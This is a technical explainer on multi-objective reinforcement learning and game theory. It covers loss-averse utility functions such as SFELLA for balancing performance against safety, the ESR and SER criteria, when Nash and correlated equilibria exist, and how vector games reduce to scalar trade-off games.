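When there are dozens of objectives, almost any action makes at least one worse, so an agent that follows a strict rule like the minimum, judging each action by its worst effect, will usually do nothing. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values* (2021), call this decision paralysis. They looked for functions between the minimum and the plain sum that would penalise losses heavily without ruling out every action that causes a small loss.

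Their functions transform each objective separately and then add the results. Doing nothing scores zero, and each further unit of an objective never adds more than the one before. The most successful, which they call split-function exp-log loss aversion (SFELLA), uses a logarithm for gains and an exponential for losses:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(cx + 1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-cx} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

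Here c sets the scale. The four functions differ greatly in how much gain on one objective makes up for a loss on another. With c = 1 and a loss of 3, the formulas give these figures:

| Function | Formula | Utility of a loss of 3 | Gain that makes up for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (ELA) | 1 − e⁻ˣ | −19.1 | None is large enough |
| Split exp-log (SFELLA) | As above | −19.1 | About 194 million |
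| Linear-exponential (LELA) | 1 − e⁻ˣ + x | −22.1 | About 21 |
| Squared error (SEBA) | x for performance, −x² for alignment | −9, for a loss of alignment | 9 |

SFELLA therefore almost rules out losses of this size, but it still responds to gains. ELA gives nearly the same value to all gains above about 3, because its value can never exceed 1.

Smith and colleagues tested the functions in four gridworlds, simple tasks where an agent moves between squares. The agent received one reward for performance and another for alignment, which here meant avoiding side effects. In one task, it carried bottles to a destination and could drop and permanently break some on the way. They compared the functions with an existing method that first reaches a threshold on alignment and then maximises performance. To see how much the choice of units matters, they also ran each task with one of the two rewards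 multiplied by 0.01, 0.1, 10 or 100.

After 5,000 episodes of training, the best new function and the threshold method performed almost equally well, but they differed during training. With performance rewards multiplied by 100 in the breakable-bottles task, SFELLA averaged 5.38, the threshold method 2.04 and ELA −16.27. With alignment rewards multiplied by 100 instead, SFELLA averaged −4.33, the threshold method −0.21 and ELA 4.00. The threshold method was also slightly better in a box-pushing task.

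This is modest evidence for SFELLA. The tasks were small, there were only two objectives, and no function was best everywhere. The score was itself a weighted sum, in which a unit of alignment counted for 10 to 50 units of performance, so it doesn't measure how well each function expresses a nonlinear preference. Smith and colleagues applied the functions to the agent's estimates of expected return. This is closer to SER than to ESR, so we can infer little from the results about agents that must avoid losses in every run.

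### Finding out what users want

Designers often settle on a reward by trial and error. They write one, train the agent and adjust the numbers until its behaviour is acceptable. In *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) object that an acceptable policy may still be far from the best one, because the designer has tried only a few of the possible rewards. The effects of the weights are also hard to predict, since doubling the weight on power output may not double the power. And engineers end up deciding how much flood risk to accept for the sake of irrigation, which a government should decide.

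Two studies of a wet clutch, a mechanical part that should engage both quickly and smoothly, show that trying several utility functions can help. The earlier study used a single reward and got acceptable results. The later one tried several utility functions with various settings, and some of the resulting policies were better than the earlier ones.

Asking users for their weights may not help much either. Roijers and colleagues argue that weighing hypothetical trade-offs can be much harder than choosing among actual alternatives. They imagine a new train line that would make a transport system more efficient but obstruct a beautiful view. A planner who can't put a number on the view may still be able to choose between two finished plans. In such cases, the system can compute a set of policies and let users pick one without writing down a utility function.

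If the set is too large to inspect, the designer can estimate a utility function from users' answers to simpler questions. Rădulescu and colleagues suggest asking users to score or rank outcomes. Hayes and colleagues describe a method by Zintgraf and others that asks users which of two outcomes they prefer and fits a Gaussian process to the answers. A Gaussian process is a statistical model that here estimates the utility of every outcome and how uncertain each estimate is. The method also assumes that more of any objective is never worse, so it doesn't have to learn this from the answers.

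The questions a designer has to ask users depend on the criterion. Under SER, the agent compares only average vectors, so a full ranking of vectors is enough. Under ESR, the sizes of the differences in utility matter too. For instance, p₁ · p₂ and its square root rank all non-negative vectors in the same order, but they would lead an ESR agent to opposite choices between a certain (2, 2) and an even chance of (3, 3) or (0, 0). The product gives 4 for the certain outcome and an expected 4.5 for the gamble, while the square root gives 2 and 1.5. The designer therefore has to ask users about gambles as well.

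Questions about gambles can also help to identify the criterion. If someone with nonlinear preferences thinks that an even chance of (10, 0) or (0, 10) is as good as a guaranteed (5, 5), they are probably applying their utility function to the average payoff.

### A constructed example: output and safety

The numbers in this example are invented. A factory agent can run in three modes, which always produce the following payoffs for output and safety:

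$$a = (10, 0), \qquad b = (0, 10), \qquad c = (3, 6)$$

The owner wants as much output as possible, provided that safety is at least 5. Only c produces anything within that limit.

Like the balanced policy (4, 4) in the earlier example, c is a compromise that no weighted sum selects. It scores at least as high as a only if the weight on output is at most 6/13 (about 0.46), and at least as high as b only if that weight is at least 4/7 (about 0.57).

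Suppose the engineer replaces the weighted sum with a utility equal to output if safety is at least 5, and 0 otherwise. An ESR agent scores each run separately. Modes a and b are worth 0 and c is worth 3, so the agent always chooses c.

An SER agent can do better by its own criterion. If it runs a with probability q and b otherwise, its average payoff is (10q, 10 − 10q). The average safety is at least 5 when q is at most 1/2, and at q = 1/2 the average payoff is (5, 5), with a utility of 5. Adding c to the mixture with probability z lowers the utility to at most 5 − z.

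The SER agent thus gets a utility of 5 instead of 3, but it breaches the safety limit in half its runs. Those runs produce all of its output, and the other runs, in mode b, only raise the average.

Choosing at random does not guarantee even the average. If the agent picks a mode at random for each of 100 runs, there is about a 46% chance that it will choose a more than 50 times, which would bring the actual average safety below 5. Strictly alternating a and b would prevent this. Under SER, the agent has no reason to alternate, because random choice and alternation have the same expected payoff.

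ESR has a weakness too. Suppose the factory adds a fourth mode, d, which produces (10, 6) half the time and (10, 0) the other half. Its utility under ESR is 5, so the agent prefers it to c even though it breaches the limit in half its runs. This happens because the utility function treats a breach as no worse than producing nothing. If the owner considers it worse, the utility of a breach should be below zero. With a utility of −20 for each breach, d is worth ½ · 10 − ½ · 20 = −5, and the agent prefers c again.

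### When to use ESR and when to use SER

The example bears out the rule that ESR is right when each run matters in itself and SER when only the long-run average does.

Medical treatment is a common example for ESR. As *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments* (2024) explains, a treatment plan may trade the chance of a cure against side effects, and each patient cares about their own result, not the average over all patients. ESR also accounts for the spread of outcomes, which is why *Monte Carlo Tree Search Algorithms for Risk-Aware and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes it as "naturally risk-aware".

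*A Review of the Deep Sea Treasure problem* (2021) assigns ESR to an algorithm that searches for a good neural network design, because the user runs the search only once. It assigns SER to a traffic-light controller, because the controller operates many times and has to route traffic consistently well.

The traffic example shows why repetition alone doesn't justify SER. A controller that causes gridlock one evening in ten can still have an excellent average, so SER doesn't guarantee consistency. A self-driving car also makes many trips, but a comfortable trip on Tuesday doesn't make up for a crash on Monday. The designer should therefore ask whether good runs compensate for bad ones. They do for a budget, because money saved on one trip can be spent on the next, but not for a safety limit that protects a different person in each run.

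SER also requires users to accept randomness whenever the best policy is a mixture. Hayes and colleagues note that patients would probably object if a system chose their medicines at random.

A designer can't assume that an existing method uses the right criterion for their problem. SER is more common in single-agent research and ESR in research on games, but Rădulescu and colleagues found that papers in both fields typically don't state which one they use or explain why. An algorithm taken from single-agent research may therefore optimise averages when the designer needs every run to be safe.

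### Different criteria in the same game

Two agents in one game may need different criteria. Ropke and colleagues give the example of a small apartment-building gym with a treadmill and some weights. One player is a resident who goes there occasionally, and the other is an athlete. Both want to improve their cardiovascular health and strength, but if they choose the same equipment, they have to wait, which makes the workout less effective. Each vector lists cardiovascular benefit and then strength, with the resident's vector first.

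| | Athlete runs | Athlete lifts |
|---|---|---|
| **Resident runs** | (4, 1); (4, 1) | (5, 1); (1, 4) |
| **Resident lifts** | (1, 4); (5, 1) | (1, 3); (1, 3) |

The resident cares mostly about running and has the utility function p₁² + p₂. The athlete wants balance and has the utility function p₁ · p₂. Since the resident judges each visit separately, ESR applies. The athlete follows a long training schedule and cares about its average effect, so SER applies.

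The resident always runs, because running is worth 17 if the athlete runs and 26 if the athlete lifts, while lifting is worth only 5 or 4.

If the athlete runs with probability x, the athlete's average payoff is then (1 + 3x, 4 − 3x), which has the utility

$$(1 + 3x)(4 - 3x) = 4 + 9x - 9x^2$$

The utility reaches its maximum of 6.25 at x = 1/2, where the average is (2.5, 2.5). The game therefore has one equilibrium, in which the resident always runs and the athlete divides sessions equally between running and lifting.

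An athlete who used ESR would have no reason to train this way. When the resident is on the treadmill, a session is worth 4 whether the athlete runs or lifts, so every mixture is also worth 4. Always running and always lifting would both be equilibria, although Ropke and colleagues point out that such one-sided training hinders progress and can cause injuries. Even the athlete's best single outcome, running while the resident lifts, is worth only 5.

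Against the athlete's equal mixture, the resident prefers running to lifting under either criterion. Running is worth 21.5 under ESR and 21.25 under SER, while lifting is worth 4.5 under both.

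## Checking whether a stable outcome exists

The gym game has an equilibrium even though the athlete averages over visits. Some other games under SER have none, so a designer has to check that an equilibrium exists before trying to find it. Whether one exists depends mostly on how the players' utility functions treat mixtures of payoff vectors.

### A game with no equilibrium under SER

Ropke and colleagues give an example with two players and two actions each. Both players have the utility function p₁² + p₂², which favours lopsided results. The row player's vector comes first.

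| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| **A** | (2, 0); (1, 0) | (1, 0); (0, 2) |
| **B** | (0, 1); (2, 0) | (0, 2); (0, 1) |

When both players choose the same action, the row player gets a utility of 4 and the column player gets 1. When they choose different actions, the row player gets 1 and the column player gets 4. Whoever gets 1 can get 4 by switching, so no pair of pure strategies is stable. If both start at A, the column player switches to B, the row player follows, the column player returns to A, and the row player follows again, which brings them back to where they started.

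Rock-paper-scissors has the same kind of cycle, and mixing solves it. In this game, mixing doesn't help under SER. Suppose the column player chooses A with probability q. The row player's average payoff is then (1 + q, 0) from A and (0, 2 − q) from B. If the row player chooses A with probability p, the utility of the average is

$$p^2(1+q)^2 + (1-p)^2(2-q)^2$$

As a function of p, this is a parabola that opens upwards, so it is highest at p = 0 or p = 1. The row player should always choose A if q is above 1/2 and always B if q is below 1/2. At q = 1/2, A and B are each worth 2.25, but an equal mixture of them is worth only 1.125. The same reasoning applies to the column player, whose two options are (2 − p, 0) and (0, 1 + p). Since neither player ever mixes, any equilibrium would have to be pure, and no pure equilibrium exists.

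Ropke and colleagues prove a general result that explains this. A utility function is strictly quasiconvex if a mixture of two different vectors is always strictly worse than the better of them. Under SER, a player with such a function mixes only between actions that give the same average vector. In this game, A gives a payoff only on the first objective and B only on the second, so their vectors always differ.

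Under ESR, the same game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players choose each action half the time. Against an opponent who does this, A, B and every mixture of them are each worth 2.5. Under SER, the same strategies give each player an average payoff of (0.75, 0.75), which is worth 1.125, and either player could double that by sticking to one action.

The two criteria differ when A and B tie. Under ESR, a tie makes every mixture equally good, so the row player can choose the one mixture that gives the column player no reason to change strategy. Under SER, the row player switches from always playing B to always playing A as q passes 1/2, and never plays the mixture that would end the cycle.

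### Utilities that increase in every objective

The utility function does not seem to be to blame. The payoffs in this game are never negative, and for such payoffs p₁² + p₂² is strictly increasing, which is what Roijers and colleagues generally ask of a utility function. Ropke and colleagues don't require utility to increase with the payoffs, and if payoffs were negative, this function would reward making them worse.

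Lin and colleagues prove in Proposition D.9 that an SER equilibrium may not exist even when both utility functions are continuous and strictly increasing in every objective. Their example halves all the payoffs, so that every reward lies between 0 and 1. In each pure profile, one player has a utility of 1/4 and can raise it to 1 by switching.

Lin and colleagues treat this as a reason to prefer the Pareto-Nash equilibrium, in which no player alone can improve one objective without worsening another. Such an equilibrium always exists, but the guarantee is of little use in this game. With the original payoffs, every joint strategy is a Pareto-Nash equilibrium, including those in which a player could quadruple its utility by switching. This is because the row player can reach only the vectors on the line between (1 + q, 0) and (0, 2 − q), where it can gain on one objective only by losing on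 the other, and the column player is in the same position. The concept is meant for cases where nobody knows the utility functions, and it can't replace the missing equilibrium when the designer does know them.

### Why a preference for balance guarantees an equilibrium

Ropke and colleagues also prove that a finite MONFG has at least one Nash equilibrium, possibly in mixed strategies, if every player uses SER and has a continuous, quasiconcave utility function.

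The proof starts from the fact that averages are linear. Hold the other players' strategies $s_{-i}$ fixed and let player i mix two of its own strategies, s and s′. The average payoff vector is then the same mixture of the two average vectors:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{p}_i(\lambda s + (1-\lambda)s',\, s_{-i})\big] = \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{p}_i(s, s_{-i})\big] + (1-\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{p}_i(s', s_{-i})\big]$$

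Because the utility function is quasiconcave, the mixture is worth at least as much as the worse of s and s′. If s and s′ are both best responses, each with utility m, their mixture is worth at least m. No response is worth more than m, so the mixture is also a best response. The set of best responses therefore has no gaps, unlike in the game above, where A and B could both be best responses while everything between them was worse.

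The rest follows from continuity. A best response exists because a continuous function reaches its maximum on a closed and bounded set, such as the set of mixed strategies. If the other players' strategies approach a limit, best responses to them can only approach a best response to that limit. Under these conditions, Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees a joint strategy in which everyone is playing a best response. Ropke and colleagues reach the same result by treating each mixed strategy as a single choice in a game with infinitely many choices and applying a known existence theorem for such games.

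The payoffs of the 2×2 game show what difference the shape of the utility function makes. Suppose both players have the product p₁ · p₂ as their utility function, which is quasiconcave for non-negative payoffs. The row player's utility is then

$$p(1+q)\cdot(1-p)(2-q) = p(1-p)\,(1+q)(2-q)$$

The last two factors are positive for every q, so the best choice is always p = 1/2. By the same calculation, the column player's best choice is always q = 1/2. The only equilibrium is now equal mixing, which both lopsided players wanted to abandon. It gives each player a utility of 0.75², or about 0.56.

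Under SER, players who prefer balanced results often gain by spreading their probability across actions, and they can shift that probability gradually as the others change their behaviour. Economists often assume such preferences, and Röpke, Roijers and colleagues (2023) report in *A Study of Nash Equilibria in Multi-Objective Normal-Form Games* that researchers have considered them a suitable representation of human preferences. The weighted sum, the minimum, the Tchebycheff function and the loss-averse sum from the previous section all qualify, as does the product when payoffs are never negative.

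Every player who uses SER must have a continuous, quasiconcave utility function. Players who use ESR don't need one, because a player's expected utility under ESR is linear in its own probabilities, whatever the shape of its utility function. The proof therefore also covers games that mix the two criteria, such as the gym game, where only the athlete uses SER and the athlete's utility function, the product, meets the condition.

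An equilibrium can also exist when the condition fails. For example, suppose all players receive the same reward vector and share one continuous utility function, like several agents working for one company. Some joint strategy gives the highest shared utility, and no player can improve on it alone, so it is an equilibrium whatever shape the utility function has.

### Threshold utilities

Threshold functions fall outside the theorem because they are discontinuous. If an agent's average safety is exactly at the required level, a tiny change in another agent's behaviour can push it below that level and reduce the agent's utility to zero. An equilibrium may still exist, but whether one is guaranteed depends on what the agent wants once it has reached the threshold.

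Rădulescu and colleagues' example of a discontinuous utility is the pass mark, a fixed benefit for reaching a required level on one objective. If all players have such utilities, an SER equilibrium exists. If each player instead maximized its average payoff on the objective with the pass mark, the game would have an equilibrium because that utility is linear. In that equilibrium, no player can raise its average on that objective by changing only its own strategy. A player below the pass mark therefore cannot reach it alone, and a player who has reached it has nothing more to gain, so the equilibrium is also stable under the original utilities.

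The result is different for an agent that wants as much output as possible while meeting a minimum safety level. In an example with invented numbers, a factory can run carefully or fast, and its payoff vector lists output, then safety. The factory's utility is its average output if its average safety is at least 5, and 0 otherwise.

| | Supplier quiet | Supplier busy |
|---|---|---|
| **Factory careful** | (1, 5) | (1, 5) |
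| **Factory fast** | (2, 5) | (2, 4) |

The supplier has a linear utility function. It gets 1 if it is busy while the factory runs fast, or quiet while the factory runs carefully, and 0 otherwise.

If the factory runs fast with probability p and the supplier is busy with probability q, the factory's average safety is 5 − pq. Whenever q is above zero, any chance of running fast breaches the limit, so the factory always runs carefully. When q is zero, the factory always runs fast. But the supplier wants to be busy if the factory always runs fast and quiet if it always runs carefully. Their best responses therefore cycle, and there is no equilibrium, even though both utility functions are quasiconcave. Giving safety strict priority over output leads to the same cycle. Under ESR, the game has an equilibrium in which each player chooses each action half the time.

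The problem arises because the factory can only just meet its limit. If the limit were 4.5 instead of 5, there would be an equilibrium in which the supplier is always busy and the factory runs fast half the time, with an average output of 1.5 and an average safety of exactly 4.5. More generally, the existence proof works again if output is never negative and every player with a limit can meet it with room to spare, whatever the others do. Each such player's set of strategies that respect the limit then changes gradually as the other players change their strategies.

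A designer could also replace the limit with a steep penalty. Suppose the factory loses 20 units of utility for each unit by which its average safety falls short of 5. This utility function is continuous and quasiconcave, so an equilibrium must exist. At equilibrium, the supplier is busy 5% of the time and the factory runs fast half the time. This outcome is stable, but the average safety is 4.975, slightly below the original limit.

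### Coordinating players with a signal

When a game has no Nash equilibrium, an outside signal may still make a stable outcome possible. In a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974, a device draws a joint action from a known distribution and tells each player only its own action. The distribution is an equilibrium if no player gains by departing from its recommended action while the others follow theirs.

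Rădulescu and colleagues illustrate this with the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can swerve or drive on. Both get 6 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. In the mixed Nash equilibrium, each driver expects about 4.67. Suppose a device recommends swerving to both drivers with probability 1/2, and to each driver alone with probability 1/4. Each driver then expects 5.25, and neither gains by disobeying the device. An ordinary finite game always has a correlated equilibrium, because it always has a Nash equilibrium and every Nash equilibrium is also a correlated equilibrium. The same is true under ESR, because applying the players' utility functions to each cell produces an ordinary finite game.

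Under SER, it matters whether a player averages before or after it learns its recommendation, so Rădulescu and colleagues define two versions. In a single-signal equilibrium, each player judges each recommendation separately. They give the example of a smart grid in which the signal is the price of electricity for the next hour or more, and agents decide every ten minutes whether to run a task. Other prices that might have occurred don't matter to the agent. Write $a_{-i}$ for what the device recommends to the other players. For every recommendation r that player i may receive and every other action b, the definition requires

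$$u_i\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{p}_i(r, a_{-i}) \mid r]\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{p}_i(b, a_{-i}) \mid r]\big)$$

In a multi-signal equilibrium, the device draws a new signal for every play, and each player cares about its average payoff over all of them. A player departs by adopting a rule δ that replaces each recommendation with an action of its own choice. For every such rule, the definition requires

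$$u_i\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{p}_i(a_i, a_{-i})]\big) \;\ge\; u_i\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{p}_i(\delta(a_i), a_{-i})]\big)$$

### The (Im)balancing act game

Rădulescu and colleagues test both versions on a game they call the (Im)balancing act. Both players receive the same vector.

| | Column plays L | Column plays M | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays L** | (4, 0) | (3, 1) | (2, 2) |
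| **Row plays M** | (3, 1) | (2, 2) | (1, 3) |
| **Row plays R** | (2, 2) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |

The row player's utility function, p₁² + p₂², rewards unbalanced results, while the column player's, p₁ · p₂, rewards balanced ones.

The game becomes simpler if L counts as +1, M as 0 and R as −1. Let x be the row player's average on this scale and y the column player's. The average payoff vector is then (2 + x + y, 2 − x − y), and the utilities under SER are

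$$u_{\text{row}} = 8 + 2(x+y)^2, \qquad u_{\text{column}} = 4 - (x+y)^2$$

The column player wants x + y to be zero and can always make it so by choosing y = −x. But the row player wants x + y to be as far from zero as possible, and can always make it at least 1 or at most −1 by playing L or R every time. No joint strategy satisfies both, so the game has no Nash equilibrium under SER. The column player's utility function is continuous and quasiconcave, so an equilibrium is no longer guaranteed when even one player's utility function is not quasiconcave.

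*A Utility-Based Perspective on Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making* (Rădulescu, 2020) presents a signal as a single-signal correlated equilibrium of this game. The signal always recommends M to the column player, and it recommends L to the row player with probability 0.25 and R with probability 0.75. The longer analysis by Rădulescu and colleagues uses the same signal with the two probabilities swapped.

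The row player has no reason to disobey. It knows the column player will choose M, so L gives (3, 1) and R gives (1, 3), both worth 10, while M gives (2, 2), worth 8. Mixing L and R would move the average payoff closer to (2, 2), which is worth less.

The column player always hears M, so it learns nothing about the row player's action. Its options are:

| Column player's choice | Average payoff | Utility p₁ · p₂ |
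|---|---|---|
| Always M, as recommended | (1.5, 2.5) | 3.75 |
| Always L | (2.5, 1.5) | 3.75 |
| Always R | (0.5, 3.5) | 1.75 |
| L and M half the time each | (2, 2) | 4 |

No single action beats the recommendation, but an equal mixture of L and M does. The signal still satisfies the published definition, because that definition only compares the recommendation with other single actions. In ordinary games this makes no difference, since a mixture is never better than the best action in it, but under SER with a utility function like the product, a mixture can be better. The restriction to single actions is hard to justify, because Rădulescu and colleagues let players deviate to mixed strategies when they define Nash equilibria under SER. Rădulescu reports that the row player's agent kept to the signal during training, but only the other player has a reason to leave it.

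If players may randomise, the published signal is not an equilibrium, but the general claim still holds. A signal can stabilise this game if it recommends L and R to the row player with equal probability and M to the column player. The column player's average payoff is then (2, 2), which is worth 4, the most it can get from any strategy. The row player still gets 10 from following either recommendation and can't do better.

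The claim doesn't hold in a smaller version of the game, where Rădulescu and colleagues remove M and propose a signal that recommends each of the four remaining pairs of actions with probability 1/4. The column player does better by ignoring this signal. Following either recommendation gives it an expected payoff of (3, 1) or (1, 3), with utility 3, while mixing L and R equally gives (2, 2), with utility 4. No other signal is stable either. Because the column player can always get (2, 2) by randomising, a stable signal would have to give it (2, 2) after every recommendation. The signal would therefore have to recommend opposite actions to the two players. But a row player told R could then switch to L and turn (2, 2) into (4, 0), raising its utility from 8 to 16.

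Rădulescu and colleagues make the same kind of mistake in a third game, which uses the same two utility functions. They list (L, L), (M, M) and (R, R) as Nash equilibria under SER, but only (M, M) is one. When the row player chooses L, the column player gets (4, 1) from L, (1, 2) from M and (2, 1) from R. Always choosing L gives the column player a utility of 4, but choosing L five times in six and M otherwise gives an average payoff of about (3.5, 1.17), with a utility of about 4.08. So (L, L) is not an equilibrium, and (R, R) fails in a similar way. Anyone checking an SER equilibrium by hand therefore has to test mixtures as well as single actions, unless the player's utility function is quasiconvex.

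The single-signal definition has another problem if the device draws a signal once and then keeps it. The row player then does the same thing in every play, so the column player's actual average is (3, 1) or (1, 3), worth 3, rather than the (2, 2) that the definition assigns to it under the equal-probability signal. A column player who noticed that the row player always chooses L could respond with R and get (2, 2) every time. The equilibrium therefore depends on the column player not learning from what it observes, which is a strong assumption for a learning agent.

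Under the multi-signal definition, no signal gives a stable outcome in the (Im)balancing act game. With Rădulescu's signal, the row player's average over both recommendations is (1.5, 2.5), worth 8.5, and it could get 10 by ignoring the signal and always choosing R. With any signal, the row player will obey only if the signal already makes x + y as extreme as it can. The signal must therefore recommend L every time, with y at zero or above, or R every time, with y at zero or below. The column player can then bring the average back to (2, 2) by always choosing R in the first case or L in the second. This argument uses only deviations to single actions, so it holds whether or not players may randomise.

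A multi-signal equilibrium exists whenever a Nash equilibrium exists under SER. The device can draw each player's action independently, using the probabilities from the Nash equilibrium. A player who replaces some recommendations with other actions is then playing a different mixed strategy, which brings no gain because the original strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

### Guarantees for each type of utility function

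When players have quasiconvex utility functions, an equilibrium is not guaranteed under SER, but a designer can still look for pure equilibria. Röpke and colleagues prove that these are exactly the pure equilibria of the trade-off game, the ordinary game made by applying each player's utility function to its payoffs in every cell. They add that at least one exists if the trade-off game is a potential game. In such a game, a single function of the joint action rises by exactly as much as any player gains by changing its own action alone, so the joint action with the highest value of this function is stable.

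The table assumes a finite game in which each combination of actions gives each player one fixed payoff vector. Unless otherwise noted, the condition on utility must hold for every player.

| Utility functions | Criterion | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Any | ESR | A Nash equilibrium, which is also a correlated equilibrium |
| Linear | ESR or SER | A Nash equilibrium, and the same ones under both criteria |
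| Continuous and quasiconcave | SER | A Nash equilibrium, which is also a multi-signal correlated equilibrium |
| Continuous and quasiconcave for SER players, any for ESR players | Both in one game | A Nash equilibrium |
| One continuous function shared by all players, who also share the reward vector | SER | A Nash equilibrium |
| Pass mark on one objective | SER | A Nash equilibrium, despite the discontinuity |
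| Output under a limit, with output never negative | SER | A Nash equilibrium if every player can always meet its limit with something to spare, otherwise none guaranteed |
| Quasiconvex | SER | None in general, but a pure Nash equilibrium if the trade-off game is a potential game |
| Continuous and strictly increasing in every objective | SER | None without a further condition such as quasiconcavity |
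| Quasiconcave for some players and quasiconvex for others | SER | None in general, though a single-signal correlated equilibrium can exist where no Nash equilibrium does |

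## Reducing the game to an ordinary finite game

A designer who knows that an equilibrium exists still has to find strategies that form one. Many algorithms find equilibria in games whose payoffs are single numbers, so the obvious approach is to convert the vector game into such a game and run one of those algorithms. Rădulescu and colleagues prove that this works whenever all players use ESR. Under SER it works only in some cases, and in the others the solver still returns an answer without any sign that it is wrong.

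### Building the trade-off game

The procedure has four steps.

1. List every joint action and the payoff vector it gives each player.
2. Apply each player's utility function to that player's vector in every cell. The resulting table of single numbers is the trade-off game.
3. Run a standard solver on the trade-off game.
4. Use the solution in the original game. Both games have the same players and actions, so the strategies need no translation.

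In the (Im)balancing act game from the previous section, the row player's utility function is p₁² + p₂² and the column player's is p₁ · p₂. Applying them to the nine cells gives this trade-off game, with the row player's utility first:

| | Column plays L | Column plays M | Column plays R |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Row plays L** | 16, 0 | 10, 3 | 8, 4 |
| **Row plays M** | 10, 3 | 8, 4 | 10, 3 |
| **Row plays R** | 8, 4 | 10, 3 | 16, 0 |

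No cell is stable, because in each one at least one player would rather switch. But there is a mixed equilibrium in which the column player always chooses M and the row player chooses L and R with equal probability. The row player gets 10 from either action and would get only 8 from M. The column player gets 3 from M and would average 2 from either L or R.

If both players use ESR, the designer has nothing more to do. If they use SER, the procedure returns the same strategies even though the game has no Nash equilibrium. Those strategies give an average payoff vector of (2, 2), which is worth 8 to the row player, who could get 10 by always choosing L.

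### Why the reduction is exact under ESR

Write $f_i(a) = u_i(\mathbf{p}_i(a))$ for player i's entry in the trade-off game. The player's expected payoff in that game is then

$$\sum_{a} f_i(a) \prod_{j} s_j(a_j) = \sum_{a} u_i\big(\mathbf{p}_i(a)\big) \prod_{j} s_j(a_j) = \text{ESR}_i$$

The two games give every player the same value for every joint strategy, so they have the same best responses and the same Nash and correlated equilibria. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the utility function, which can be discontinuous.

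The designer should still keep the original vectors. In the table above, (3, 1) and (1, 3) both give the row player 10, although (3, 1) is three times as good on the first objective. If the trade-off game has several equilibria and the designer wants the one with the most safety, they need the vectors to identify it.

### What a standard solver can find

Pure equilibria are the simplest to find. A program checks each cell and keeps it if no player gains by switching to another action. With two players and 100 actions each, there are 10,000 cells and about 2 million comparisons. The program can avoid most of these comparisons by first recording each player's best utility against every combination of the others' actions, which leaves one comparison per player in each cell. A large number of players is a bigger obstacle. Twenty players with five actions each have about 95 trillion joint actions,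 too many to store as a table.

Correlated equilibria require linear programming, which maximises a weighted sum of unknowns subject to constraints that are also weighted sums. The unknowns are the probabilities σ(a) with which the device draws each joint action. They must be non-negative and sum to 1, and no player may gain by disobeying. For every player i, every recommendation r and every other action b, this means

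$$\sum_{a_{-i}} \sigma(r, a_{-i})\,\big[f_i(r, a_{-i}) - f_i(b, a_{-i})\big] \ge 0$$

The differences in brackets are fixed numbers from the trade-off game, so the constraints are linear in σ. Rădulescu and colleagues note that the computation takes polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. The designer can also choose what to maximise. In Chicken, maximising the drivers' total utility yields the signal described in the previous section. Under SER, the probabilities are inside the utility functions, so the designer may have to solve a nonlinear problem instead.

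Mixed Nash equilibria are harder to find. Finding any Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete even with two players, which means it is as hard as any problem in a large class for which nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm. The Lemke–Howson algorithm, published in 1964, always finds one in a two-player game and is often fast, but the number of steps can grow exponentially with the size of the game. Finding a particular kind of equilibrium, such as one whose total utility exceeds a given level, is NP-hard.

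Two-player zero-sum games are an exception, because linear programming solves them. Before using it, the designer has to check that the players' utilities sum to zero, since payoff vectors that sum to zero don't guarantee this. For example, if one player receives (2, 0), the other receives (−2, 0), and both have the utility function p₁² + p₂², each gets a utility of 4.

### Pure equilibria under SER

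For an SER player, the solver generally gets the value of a mixture wrong, because it averages utilities instead of payoff vectors. It still values single cells correctly, because an outcome that is sure to occur has the same utility under both criteria. Ropke and colleagues use this to prove that every pure equilibrium under SER is also an equilibrium under ESR, whatever the utility functions are.

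A pure SER equilibrium is also an ESR equilibrium. At a pure SER equilibrium, no player gains by switching to another single action, and the same holds under ESR because the outcomes being compared involve no randomness. Mixing can't help an ESR player either, because a mixture's utility is the average of its actions' utilities, which is never more than the best of them.

To find every pure SER equilibrium, the designer therefore only needs to check the pure equilibria of the trade-off game. If the trade-off game has none, as in the (Im)balancing act game, no pure SER equilibrium exists.

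Some of the candidates may fail, because an SER player can prefer a mixture to every single action. Quasiconvex utility rules this out. If a player's actions lead to the vectors **x**₁, …, **x**ₘ and the player mixes them with probabilities α₁, …, αₘ, then

$$u\Big(\sum_{k} \alpha_k \mathbf{x}_k\Big) \le \max_{k} u(\mathbf{x}_k)$$

At a pure ESR equilibrium, each player's action already achieves the maximum on the right-hand side, so no mixture can improve on it. The pure equilibria under ESR and SER are therefore the same when all players have quasiconvex utility functions. Ropke and colleagues don't assume the functions are continuous, so the result covers utility functions that set a pass mark on one objective.

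The theorem has limited use for alignment because a designer who wants an agent to balance performance against safety is likely to choose the product, the minimum or a loss-averse sum, and these functions generally aren't quasiconvex. The weighted sum is quasiconvex, but it is also linear, and with linear utility all equilibria are already the same under both criteria. The theorem is most useful for players who favour lopsided results or only have to reach a threshold.

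### Groups that use both criteria

A group may also include players of both kinds. Röpke and colleagues give the example of an employer who repeatedly offers jobs on the same terms to different people. Each applicant applies once and cares about that one result, so ESR applies. The employer cares about the whole team, where one person's talents can make up for what another lacks, so SER applies. A Nash equilibrium in such a group is a joint strategy in which no player can do better, by its own criterion, by changing only its own strategy.

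Ropke and colleagues extend both results to these groups. A pure equilibrium for a group of SER players remains an equilibrium if some or all of them switch to ESR. If all utility functions are quasiconvex, the pure equilibria of the trade-off game are the pure equilibria of the group, regardless of which players use which criterion. In that case, a designer whose agents will meet agents from other companies could find these equilibria without knowing which criterion those agents use, but would still need to know their utility functions.

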